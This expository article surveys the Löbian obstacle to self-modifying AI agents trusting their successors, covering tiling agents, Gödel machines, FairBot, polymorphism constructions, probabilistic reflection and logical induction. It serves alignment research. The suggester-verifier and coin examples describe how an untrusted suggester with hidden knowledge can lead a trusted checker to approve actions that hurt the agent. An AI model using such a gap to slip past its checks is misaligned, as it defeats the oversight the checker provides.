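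If A1 gave up this principle, it could go through A0's possible inputs one by one. If A0 reads three gauges, each with ten possible values, there are 1,000 cases. In each case, A1 can run A0's program, see which action it outputs and prove directly that this action keeps the town dry. The proof no longer needs line 4, because A1 has checked A0's actions instead of relying on A0's proofs. But with 50 gauges there are 10^50 cases, which is far too many to check.

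The tiling principle is that successors resemble their parents, so one design can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. An agent that abandons this principle can still build simpler things. A1 could install a timer that opens one gate for an hour each morning, because a timer doesn't prove theorems and its effects are easy to calculate. A1 could also build a successor with a weaker formal system, but that brings back the countdown.

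Under the naturalistic principle, building an agent is an action like any other, so the parent has to judge it by its effects on G. Fallenstein and Soares based their model on work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treated an agent as part of its environment. Hutter's AIXI assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility, but an agent in Orseau and Ring's framework has to convince itself of this. It can use the same reasoning to compare small repairs with radical changes, such as spreading itself over many computers.

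Dropping the naturalistic principle removes the obstacle. The designers could give A1 a separate rule for successors that lets it build any agent that provably follows A1's own rules. A1 then needs to establish only lines 1 and 3, which it can do by reading A0's code. The rule does not require A1 to prove that A0's theorems are true, so line 4 is unnecessary and both agents can use T. The chain can continue indefinitely, and if T is sound, no agent in it will ever move a gate in a way that floods the town.

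But A1 now builds A0 without proving that this leads to G. The belief that T is sound has moved from the axioms into a rule that A1 follows but cannot justify. The designers also have to define what counts as building an agent. Suppose a computer loaded with A0's program is already in the control room, switched off. Flipping its switch is an ordinary action, so A1 would have to prove that it leads to G, which the obstacle prevents. A1 may still build an identical computer from spare parts, because the rule lets it build agents without that proof.

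The designers could extend the rule to switches, but they would then have to consider factories that make controllers, patches to one part of A0's code, and agents that somebody else built. A long chain of rewrites is likely to produce cases that nobody listed. The main argument for the naturalistic principle is that an agent that treats successors as ordinary parts of the world needs no such list.

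### The suggester and the checker

Fallenstein and Soares derived the same obstacle for an agent that uses expected utilities instead of an all-or-nothing goal like G. Their suggester-verifier architecture divides the agent into a suggester, which is intelligent but not fully trusted, and a checker, which is simple and trusted. The suggester proposes an action, together with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a fallback, such as doing nothing. If the checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback.

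If the checker works and its formal system is sound, a bad suggester can make the agent miss opportunities, but it can't make the agent score lower on its utility function than the fallback would. Fallenstein and Soares therefore relied on the suggester to find something useful, and on the checker and the fallback to avoid disaster.

Suppose the agent considers a rewrite that gives it a new suggester, a new checker and a new fallback. Its present fallback has an expected utility of 0.50. After the rewrite, the next weather forecast will be wet with probability 0.3 or dry with probability 0.7, and the new fallback is worth 0.4 if the forecast is wet and 0.6 if it is dry. Following the new fallback would therefore be worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. The rewritten agent would depart from it only for an action it had proved to be at least as good, so the rewrite should be worth at least 0.54,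 and the agent should approve it.

The flaw is in the step from "proved to be at least as good" to "at least as good", which repeats line 4. The probabilities make no difference because they describe the agent's uncertainty about the weather, while the flaw concerns the formal system. Fallenstein and Soares expected similar difficulties even in agents that use probabilities instead of proofs.

### Whether the obstacle stops the Gödel machine

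Fallenstein and Soares argued that the Gödel machine has the same problem. In their terms, it is a suggester and checker whose fallback is to remain a suggester and checker. In an example from another version of their paper, a machine G1 will by default continue as G2, which has the same proof searcher, but could instead become G2′, whose proof searcher is slightly different. To switch, G1 has to show that G2′ would obtain at least as much utility as G2. G1 cannot show this with the natural argument, that G2′ will carry out only rewrites it has proved useful, because G1 cannot infer from such a proof that the rewrite will in fact be useful.

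Schmidhuber's side replies that the target theorem requires no such inference, because it compares two utilities directly. G2 also acts on proofs whose truth G1 cannot guarantee. If G2 and G2′ would find the same proofs and make the same rewrites at the same times, any harm from an unsound system occurs on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. G1 could then approve a change that helps the problem solver earn more reward and leaves the proof search unchanged, provided the later rewrites would not undo the gain.

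A faster proof searcher is a harder case. Suppose that G2′ finds the same theorems as G2 in half the time. Good rewrites then arrive sooner, but if the formal system is unsound, so do ruinous ones, and some of these may now arrive within the machine's lifetime when they would otherwise have come too late. G1 can't rule this out from within the system, so it can't simply argue that sooner is better. This affects even Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which looked like one of the easiest rewrites to justify. The machine could avoid the difficulty by giving the saved cycles to the problem solver and keeping the proof search on its old schedule, but it would then lose the benefit of a faster search.

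The harms also cancel only if both options contain a proof searcher. Suppose the machine could keep running as it is and choose whether to build a second Gödel machine at another site. If it builds none, that option has no second proof searcher to offset the new machine's possible mistakes. The first machine would therefore have to prove that the second one's rewrites would do good on balance, and the most direct proof of that again needs line 4.

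Fallenstein and Soares gave another argument, which applies even when the new program never proves anything. A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own formal system is consistent. If the system is inconsistent, the machine might approve any program, including, by luck, the best one. They concluded that the machine can never prove that an action is strictly better than carrying on.

The lever example shows that this conclusion is too strong. In that example, switching at once earned more than any program found by further searching could, whether the machine chose that program for good reasons or through an inconsistency. The argument still has force when a later program could gain more than the delay loses, which may often be true if the machine will run for a long time.

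A Gödel machine can therefore rewrite itself despite the obstacle. But it lacks a straightforward proof for rewrites whose value depends on what the successor will prove, and a long series of self-improvements would consist mostly of such rewrites. Schmidhuber (2009) described a system that can improve itself in "arbitrary computable ways". The hardware does permit nearly any rewrite, but the machine will make only those for which it can prove the target theorem. Löb's theorem blocks the most obvious way to prove it for many rewrites, though it does not rule out every other way.

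### Proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. A single fixed limit on proof length does remove the obstacle in principle. For example, T can prove the statement "if b̄ → G has a proof of at most 1,000 characters, then b̄ → G is true" by checking every string of up to 1,000 characters. If one of them is a proof of b̄ → G, then T proves b̄ → G, and the statement follows. If none of them is, the "if" part is false, so the statement is true. But an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 100^1000, or 10^2000, strings of 1,000 characters, which is too many for any physical computer to check.

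*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a formal system can prove that a limited search will fail, but the proof may be longer than the limit. An agent that relied on exhaustive checks could therefore approve only successors with much smaller limits than its own, so each successor would again be more limited than the last, this time in the length of its proofs.

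A1 would do better with one short argument that covers all limits at once. Critch showed that such an argument meets a version of the original obstacle. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. For the dam, p(k) could be "if an A0 with limit k opens every gate at once, the town stays dry". Critch's parametric bounded Löb's theorem then has this form, where f(k) is the limit on the length of the proofs:

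If T ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then for some number k̂, T ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).

If A1 could prove in general that proofs within the limit are reliable on this question, T would also prove that the town stays dry when any A0 with a large enough limit opens all the gates. If that claim about the town is false and T is sound, T cannot prove it, so T cannot prove in general that the proofs are reliable either.

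The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than ℰ(c log k) for every constant c, where ℰ is a function Critch used to bound how much longer a proof becomes when it is encoded and verified within T. Critch expected ℰ to be roughly linear in a system designed for easy checking, in which case f(k) need only grow faster than the logarithm of k. The simplest choice, f(k) = k, meets that requirement.

The logarithm appears because a number k takes about log k digits to write. Critch follows the steps of Löb's derivation, using a separate Löb sentence for each k and counting the characters. One step turns an N-character proof about all k into a proof about a particular k. This takes at most 2N + log₂ k characters, plus a constant. If N is 10,000 and k is a trillion, that is about 20,040 characters plus the constant, a tiny fraction of a trillion. As the limit rises, the self-referential argument soon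 fits inside it.

Critch's main example comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Critch's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of FairBot would do. All of them either got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. Most people expect each program to wait for the other until both run out of time and defect.

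Two copies of FairBot with limit k cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) follows from the code. By Critch's theorem, T then proves p(k) for all large enough k, and the programs find the proof.

Löb's theorem blocks A1 but helps FairBot because the statement FairBot proves is about its own behaviour, and FairBot makes that statement true by acting on the proof. A proof that open gates won't flood a town can't make that true, because flooding depends on the water.

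Duclaux and colleagues have checked a version of the bounded theorem in Lean 4, a program that verifies formal proofs. Earlier derivations had assumed that the work needed to verify a proof inside the system grows only linearly with the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker, polynomial bound for a specific system and showed that it is enough.

The size of k̂ is still an open question. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to calculate an explicit threshold above which two copies of FairBot cooperate, and to determine how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion can be than the proof of its premise. Critch's theorem guarantees only that some threshold exists, so nobody can tell from it whether an agent with a particular limit, such as a million characters, is above or below the threshold.

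## Logical workarounds for the obstacle and their costs

Löb's theorem blocks the simplest way for an agent to trust a copy of itself, but it leaves room for others. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked four things of a satisfactory solution:

- Trust should not weaken down the chain. The thousandth dam controller should be able to approve a successor as readily as the first one could.
- An agent's general beliefs should fit its particular ones. If it can prove that 0 has some property, that 1 has it, and so on for every number it tries, it should not also prove that some number lacks it.
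- An agent should trust its own code. If a controller's log shows that its proof checker accepted a theorem last week, the controller should be able to rely on the theorem without seeing the proof again.
- An agent should trust an outside prover as much as itself. A theorem from an identical checker at another dam should count for as much as one of its own.

The countdown from T+n meets only the second requirement. Each of the constructions below gives up something different.

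### A countdown with no last number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains a construction nicknamed the waterfall. It is an endless series of theories, T−0, T−1, T−2 and so on, in which each theory proves that the next one is sound. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The theory T−n consists of Peano arithmetic and, for each formula φ, the axiom

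ψ(n) → ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x))

Here ∀x means "for every number x", and □ stands for provability in the next theory, T−(n+1). For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can decode n and prove that it is not such a proof, so T−n proves the soundness schema for T−(n+1). A controller that reasons in T−5 can approve a successor that reasons in T−6, which can approve one that reasons in T−7, and so on indefinitely.

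The definition looks circular, because it describes T−0 in terms of T−1, T−1 in terms of T−2, and so on without end. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

To see why the series is consistent, suppose that set theory contains a contradiction, and let N be the smallest number that encodes a proof of one. Since ψ(N) is false, the extra axioms of T−N have no effect, and T−N is just Peano arithmetic. T−(N−1) adds the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic, T−(N−2) adds the soundness schema for that theory, and so on up to T−0. The series is then an ordinary countdown from N, and set theory can prove that every theory in it is consistent.

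Set theory therefore proves that if set theory is inconsistent, T−0 is consistent. Suppose T−0 were inconsistent. Set theory would then prove that T−0 is inconsistent, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory would then be inconsistent. So T−0 is consistent as long as set theory is, and the same holds for the rest of the series.

If set theory is consistent, as mathematicians assume, N does not exist and the countdown never ends. But every theory in the series proves that N exists. Let σ be the statement that some number encodes a contradiction in set theory, and let A be the statement that every theory in the series proves σ.

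1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves A.
2. Each T−n contains Peano arithmetic, so T−n proves that the next theory proves σ.
3. By its extra axiom, T−n then proves that if ψ(n) is true, so is σ.
4. If ψ(n) is false, n itself encodes a contradiction, so σ is true in that case too.
5. So T−n proves σ, whatever n is, which is the statement A.

Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves "if A is provable, then A" and therefore, by Löb's theorem, A itself. An agent that uses T−n can confirm that any particular number does not encode a contradiction in set theory, yet it believes that some number does. The agent never contradicts itself outright, because no finite series of checks covers every number, but it fails the second requirement.

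### Leaving the button for tomorrow

The reasoning that gives a dam controller a false belief about set theory can also defeat a practical goal. Fallenstein and Soares describe a machine whose only goal is that somebody press a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can either press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same position the next day with the same code. The machine reasons that if it waits today, then tomorrow it will either press the button or wait again, and that it would wait again only if it had proved that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

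A machine that uses T−n on day n never presses the button. Each day it accepts the next day's theorem that the button will be pressed later, and each day that theorem is false. The machine could simulate any later day and find that it is still waiting, but it would still conclude that the button will eventually be pressed.

Fallenstein and Soares's version of the procrastination paradox uses a theory that has its own soundness schema as an axiom. Pressing the button has a value of 1, and waiting has whatever value the next day's machine will achieve. The machine presses by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. The added axiom lets it prove this. With ordinary set theory instead, the machine cannot trust the next day's proof, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore described the Löbian obstacle as set theory's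 solution to the paradox. A designer who removes the obstacle must ensure that the machine still presses the button.

The paradox also depends on an unusual goal, in which pressing the button in a million years is worth as much as pressing it today, and never pressing it is worth nothing. If the value of pressing it halved each day, the machine would have a reason to press it at once, and pressing it very late would be worth hardly more than never pressing it. Delay matters more than this in most real tasks. But engineers often write "eventually" in specifications, which creates a goal of exactly this kind.

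### Trust limited to safety goals

The waterfall can avoid false theorems if each theory proves less about the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a repair that came out of work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It replaces the extra axioms of each theory with a single one:

ψ(n) → "T−(n+1) is consistent"

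If set theory is consistent, this axiom is true for every n, so every theory in the new series is sound. Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for an important class of statements, which logicians call Π₁. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number passes this check", where a computer can carry out the check for any given number. For example, "the town is dry at every hour" is Π₁ if a program can calculate the water level for each hour.

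Suppose T−6 proved that the town stays dry at every hour, but the town floods at some hour, say the 400th. Calculating the water level at that hour would give a proof in T−6 that the town is not dry, so T−6 would be inconsistent. T−5 proves that T−6 is consistent, which rules this out. T−5 can therefore prove that every Π₁ theorem of T−6 is true, and a controller that uses T−5 can approve a successor that uses T−6.

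"The button gets pressed on some day" is not a Π₁ statement, because no single day could refute it if it were false. The repaired theories therefore give the machine no reason to trust that a successor will press the button later. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a goal that does have the Π₁ form.

Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that maximise utility. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the weights of the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. To compare a successor with the fallback, the agent has to compare two infinite sums, but it can replace this with infinitely many finite comparisons. For every pair of numbers T and T′, the successor's weighted rewards over the first T steps, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, must be at least as large as the fallback's weighted rewards over the first T′ steps. After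 ten steps, for instance, the successor can still earn at most 1/1024. If the rewards are computable, a program can check each pair, so the whole claim is Π₁.

Each successor loses some proving power. T−5, for example, can prove that T−6 is consistent, which T−6 itself cannot prove. Fallenstein showed that the loss is small by a standard measure of a theory's strength, its proof-theoretic ordinal. The ordinals never rise along the series, and no series of ordinals can fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Another limitation is that Peano arithmetic cannot prove for all n at once that T−n proves the next theory consistent, although the agent can prove this for each particular n. If Peano arithmetic could prove the general statement, T−0 would be inconsistent by a Löbian argument.

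Nobody can extend this approach to all goals. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the theorem that no program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, each of which proves the next 2-consistent. Roughly, a theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x that passes this check for every y". A series of sound theories that each proved the full soundness schema for the next would be such a series, so no program can list one. Łełyk and Walsh study series too complex for any program to list, but an agent could not use those because it has to write down its successor's theory.

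### One theory with an unspecified number

Fallenstein's other approach, called parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. It adds to Peano arithmetic a new symbol, κ, which stands for a number that the axioms do not specify. The resulting theory, Tκ, has the following axiom for each formula φ(κ), where □ stands for provability in Tκ itself:

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

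A theorem about κ can be trusted if κ is replaced with κ − 1, provided that κ is not 0. Each agent takes an action only if it can prove in Tκ that the action is safe for κ steps.

Suppose three successive dam controllers, Ann, Bob and Cy, all use this rule. Ann is considering whether to build Bob, which takes one step. She first proves directly that the town stays dry during that step. She then reads Bob's code and sees that Bob will either do nothing, which she can prove is safe, or take an action that he has proved safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, the axiom lets her conclude that Bob's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step she checked herself makes κ steps. If κ is 0, she has nothing to prove, because any action is safe for zero steps. She has proved that building Bob is safe for κ steps, as her rule requires, so she builds him. Bob can approve Cy by the same argument, and Cy can approve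 another controller like himself.

The theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so all the new axioms are true and so is everything that follows from them. If κ is 1, each new axiom means that if φ(κ) is provable, then φ(0) is true, which follows from the case of 0. The case of 2 follows from the case of 1 in the same way, and so on for every number. The engineers can therefore substitute 3 for κ in Ann's theorem and conclude that the town stays dry for three steps, while Ann builds Bob, Bob builds Cy, and Cy acts. Since the theorem holds for every number, they can also conclude that the town stays dry for ever.

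Löb's theorem does not interfere, because Tκ proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only under the assumption that κ > 0. It cannot prove that assumption, since all its axioms are true when κ is 0.

The same gap stops the button machine from procrastinating. If the next day's machine proves that the button will get pressed later, today's machine can conclude only that it will get pressed if κ > 0. Today's machine cannot rule out that κ is 0, so this argument does not justify waiting. No other argument could justify waiting forever, because everything Tκ proves is true. If a machine proved that the button would get pressed later, the button would get pressed.

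The drawback is that the agent trusts other people's proofs, and its own past proofs, slightly less than the proof in front of it. If Ann's log shows that her checker proved an action safe for κ steps, she can conclude only that it is safe for κ − 1 steps, and only if κ > 0. The same reduction applies to a theorem from another dam. If a theorem doesn't mention κ, such as "this sorting routine always finishes", she can conclude only that "it always finishes if κ > 0" unless she sees the proof herself. Only the engineers can get from "safe for κ steps" to "safe for ever", because Ann treats κ as one fixed number and cannot reason about what would follow if it were another.

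The method was also hard to get right. In a 2012 post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein tried it on a game in which an opponent shows the player a program's source code and the player chooses among three options, one of which is to take the winnings. Fallenstein was surprised that the method "more or less just worked", but the post now opens with a notice that its proof has a problem and refers to a new proof.

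### Borrowing strength from set theory

Model polymorphism keeps the idea of counting steps but replaces κ with an ordinary variable. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) illustrate it with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. They also wrote software that automates the reasoning.

The easiest way to keep such a system safe is to freeze the part that handles updates. The system then accepts a new version only if there is a proof that it leaves the file alone and a simple comparison shows that the proof checker and update mechanism are unchanged. The engineers have to establish only once, from outside the system, that the checker is sound. But the system can never improve the frozen part. A commenter on *seeking collaborators* would accept this limit, and was more interested in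 research that assumes a "fixed meta level" beneath an AI that can still become very powerful. The commenter thought the Löbian obstacle mattered for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but made the research considerably harder.

If the update mechanism may change too, the engineers need a stronger argument. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The argument also uses strongly inaccessible cardinals, the infinite sets whose existence standard set theory cannot prove. The sets smaller than such a cardinal form a miniature universe in which all the usual axioms are true. Let C(t) mean that there are t of these cardinals, each larger than the one before. (Fallenstein and Kumar's exact definition also sets a minimum size for the smallest universe.) The system installs version v only with a proof of this statement:

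For every t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v).

The engineers can prove the same statement about the first version, v₀. For t = 0, they check directly that v₀ itself leaves the file alone. To show that v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates, they must show that any version v it might install is safe for t updates. They may assume C(t + 1), which gives them a miniature universe that contains t inaccessible cardinals. Anything provable from the axioms is true in that universe, including the statement that came with v, so v is safe for t updates there. Fallenstein and Kumar's software then proves that Safe has the same meaning inside the miniature universe as outside it, so v is also safe for t updates outside it.

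Each update uses up one cardinal, but it also leaves one fewer update to come. The engineers have proved that v₀ meets exactly the condition it will require of its successor, so each version can justify the next with the same argument. Their proof constructs a slightly different universe, or model, for each value of t, which gives the method its name.

The remaining assumption is that C(t) is true for every t. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which is an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members. Fallenstein and Kumar note that set theorists often assume Mahlo cardinals exist. Whether such large sets exist does not affect files or floodgates. A false assumption would cause harm only if it led to a false conclusion about a program, which standard set theory cannot rule out.

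### Weaker arithmetic and weaker rules of belief

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard designed systems with less arithmetic, some of which can prove their own consistency. A system that keeps the axiom that any two numbers have a sum can prove its consistency for a restricted style of proof called semantic tableaux. To prove their consistency for the ordinary style, Willard's systems drop even the axiom that every number has a next number. They can still prove counterparts of all the Π₁ theorems of Peano arithmetic.

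Such a system would be awkward for an agent to use. The agent could check that 3 × 4 = 12, but it could not prove that any two numbers have a product, so a dam controller could not assume in general that a flow rate multiplied by a time gives a volume. The controller could also prove that its system is consistent but could not prove that it is sound, which many goals require.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* leaves out ordinary arithmetic and changes the rules for knowledge and belief. The derivation of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence and three rules. Stated for knowledge, the rules are that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, knows every theorem of the logic, and, if it knows something, knows that it knows it (positive introspection). The standard logic of knowledge, S5, implies all three and adds that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's theorem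 then implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The standard logic of belief, KD45, fails in a similar way because it requires that beliefs never contradict each other.

The proposed logics drop both positive introspection (if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it) and negative introspection (if it does not know something, it knows that it does not know it). Each logic links belief to knowledge with a weaker rule. In one, an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. In the other, it believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ. An agent in either logic may know that the gates are safe without knowing that it knows this, which limits how far it can rely on its own knowledge when it plans.

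Giving up introspection does not solve the problem, because both logics keep the rules that knowledge is true and that the agent knows every theorem, and those two rules are enough for a contradiction. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know D".

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D. That is a contradiction, so the agent does not know D.
2. D is therefore true, because it is equivalent to what line 1 has just proved.
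3. D is now a theorem, so the agent knows D, which contradicts line 1.

This is the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. The paper proposing these logics proves them safe by describing situations in which Löb's theorem fails, but no situation in which knowledge is always true can contain a sentence like D. Excluding such sentences would avoid the contradiction, but according to the paper, a realistic agent must be able to reason about them. The argument does not apply to the rules for belief alone, since a belief can be false.

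Agents in a chain could also use Löb's theorem, as FairBot does, to trust one another through a circular proof. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* considers a chain of agents that can each quit, continue to the next agent or explode, considering these options in a fixed order. Within limits on the payoffs, trust survives if each agent considers quitting first and continuing second. It fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it has a correct estimate of the payoff from continuing. That agent could prove that exploding was best if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, and its predecessor cannot prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This design is fragile because its safety depends on the order in which agents consider their options, and the post rejects such circular proofs as a robust foundation.

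### The constructions against the four requirements

| Construction | Trust that never weakens | General beliefs that fit particular ones | Trust in its own code | Equal trust in an outside prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown from T+n | No, loses one level each time | Yes | No | No, only in weaker provers |
| Waterfall | Yes, the series never ends | No, proves that set theory is inconsistent | No, only in the next theory | No, only in provers further down the series |
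| Fallenstein's sound series | Yes, for Π₁ goals | Partly, cannot prove one general claim about the whole series | No, only in the next theory | No, only in provers further down the series |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for goals counted in steps | Partly, cannot generalise from κ to every number | With a loss of one step | With a loss of one step |
| Model polymorphism | Yes, for goals counted in updates | Yes, if the large cardinals exist | At the cost of one more cardinal | At the cost of one more cardinal |
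| Willard's systems | Consistency only | Partly, multiplies case by case but not in general | Consistency only | Consistency only |
| Löb-safe logics | Do not model successors | No, contradictory if sentences can refer to themselves | Assumed, but leads to the contradiction | Do not model outside provers |

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered their constructions as technical proofs that an agent can avoid the obstacle, but in the abstract for *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* they wrote that these methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. A year later, Fallenstein and Soares had the sound series but still called a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

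## Trust between agents that reason with probabilities

A dam controller can seldom prove what the weather will do, so a realistic agent would compare expected values rather than wait for proof. Such an agent may also escape the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in 2013, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts. Unfortunately, the reason a checker can trust a stranger's proof also does not carry over to probabilities.

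### Why an expected value can mislead

A valid proof stays valid whatever else anyone learns, because adding a premise never removes a theorem. A checker can therefore accept a proof from a source it knows nothing about. An action's expected value, however, reflects what one agent knows at one time. It can change as soon as the agent learns something new, including that someone has recommended the action.

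Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper illustrates this with a coin. An action pays $50 if the coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The checker has not seen the coin and accepts any action with an expected payoff of at least $20. It calculates 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30 (misprinted as $25 in the paper) and accepts. But the suggester has seen the coin and proposes the action only on tails, so the action pays $10 whenever the checker accepts it.

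Suppose the agent's fallback pays $20. With this suggester, the agent gets $10 on tails and $20 on heads, an average of $15, so it would do better to ignore every proposal. A suggester that proposed the action only on heads would raise the average to $35. The checker fails to protect the agent from a bad suggester when the suggester knows something relevant that the checker's calculation leaves out.

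The checker should instead estimate the action's value given that the suggester has proposed it. If it doesn't know the suggester's rule, it needs to assign probabilities to the possible rules. Let q be the probability that the suggester proposes the action only on tails, and suppose that otherwise it proposes the action every time. A proposed action is then worth (10 + 50(1 − q))/(2 − q) dollars. This is at least $20 as long as q is no more than 2/3, so whether the checker should accept a proposal can depend on who makes it.

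A parent that judges a successor is in the checker's position. It needs to believe that the successor's estimates are right on average:

E(value | the successor estimates v) = v

Ordinary probability theory guarantees this if the successor starts with the parent's probabilities and updates them correctly on new evidence. If the successor also shares the parent's goal, the parent has good reason to build it. In the coin example, a parent that has to choose without seeing the coin gets $30, while a successor that looks at the coin first gets $35. The successor can approve another like itself for the same reason, so there is no countdown.

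The guarantee has two conditions that real programs don't meet. Both agents must be logically omniscient, meaning they immediately work out every consequence of their beliefs. The parent must also have consistent beliefs about probabilities, including its own, and a sentence that refers to itself can make that impossible.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

An agent that always knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign any probability to the sentence "you assign me a probability below 30%", when the sentence is addressed to that agent. If the agent assigns it a probability below 30%, the agent knows that the sentence is true and should assign it 100%. If the agent assigns it 30% or more, the agent knows that the sentence is false and should assign it 0%.

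Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz resolved the paradox in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) by making the agent's self-knowledge slightly imprecise. Their rule, probabilistic reflection, applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Under this rule, the agent has to assign the sentence a probability of exactly 30%. Any lower probability would make it certain that the sentence is true, and any higher one would make it certain that the sentence is false. At exactly 30%, the agent is certain that its probability lies between 29% and 31%, and between 29.999% and 30.001%, but it can't tell from any such interval whether the probability is below 30%. It can therefore give a 30% chance to the probability being below 30% without contradicting itself, and it never learns that the sentence is false.

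An agent can know its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. This limit is far less restrictive than the one Löb's theorem places on an agent that relies on proof, since few decisions depend on whether a probability is exactly 30%. However, Christiano and colleagues showed only that suitable probabilities exist, and Demski and colleagues note that no feasible computation produces them. A parent agent also needs reason to think its successor's beliefs are accurate, and knowing what those beliefs are does not provide it.

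### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI dropped the requirement of omniscience. Their method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them with more computing time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain it as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. The market is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

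Suppose that each day the market opens a share in the claim that a new digit of π is 7, and that each digit is too distant for anyone to calculate until much later. If the market keeps pricing these shares at 20 cents, a trader can sell one every day. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, the trader collects 20 cents a share, pays out 10 cents on average, and profits without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, even though it cannot yet calculate any of the digits.

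To construct such a market, Garrabrant and colleagues first showed that for any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. They then combined the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and set each day's prices so that the supertrader could not exploit the market. A computer can in principle carry out this procedure.

Logical inductors also trust their own future reasoning. Roughly, an inductor's price for a statement today, conditional on its price being above 70 cents on some later day, is at least about 70 cents. The exact theorem blurs the threshold, so a price just short of 70 cents partly counts. This avoids the trouble with self-referential sentences such as "today's price of this sentence is below 30 cents", for which an inductor's price approaches 30 cents.

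This comes close to the condition the parent needed in the coin example, but with two limits. First, the theorems describe what happens eventually. An inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and it may make any finite number of mistakes before it settles down. Second, prices improve only when traders can win bets against them. Suppose a controller wrongly believes that opening the spillway would be disastrous, and so never opens it. No bet on the result is ever settled, so traders cannot profit by correcting the error. The same problem arises with a rewrite the agent has never made.

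### An agent with no reason to rewrite itself

*Understanding Trust*, by former MIRI researcher Demski and colleagues, defines trust in terms of choices rather than beliefs. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and a design tiles if its earlier versions trust its later ones in this sense. An agent can therefore trust its successor without proving that the successor is safe.

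Even an agent with a fixed goal and perfect reasoning can have a motive to rewrite itself. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and then maximises its expected money refuses to pay. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 on average, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that expects to refuse would therefore rewrite itself before the toss so that it pays.

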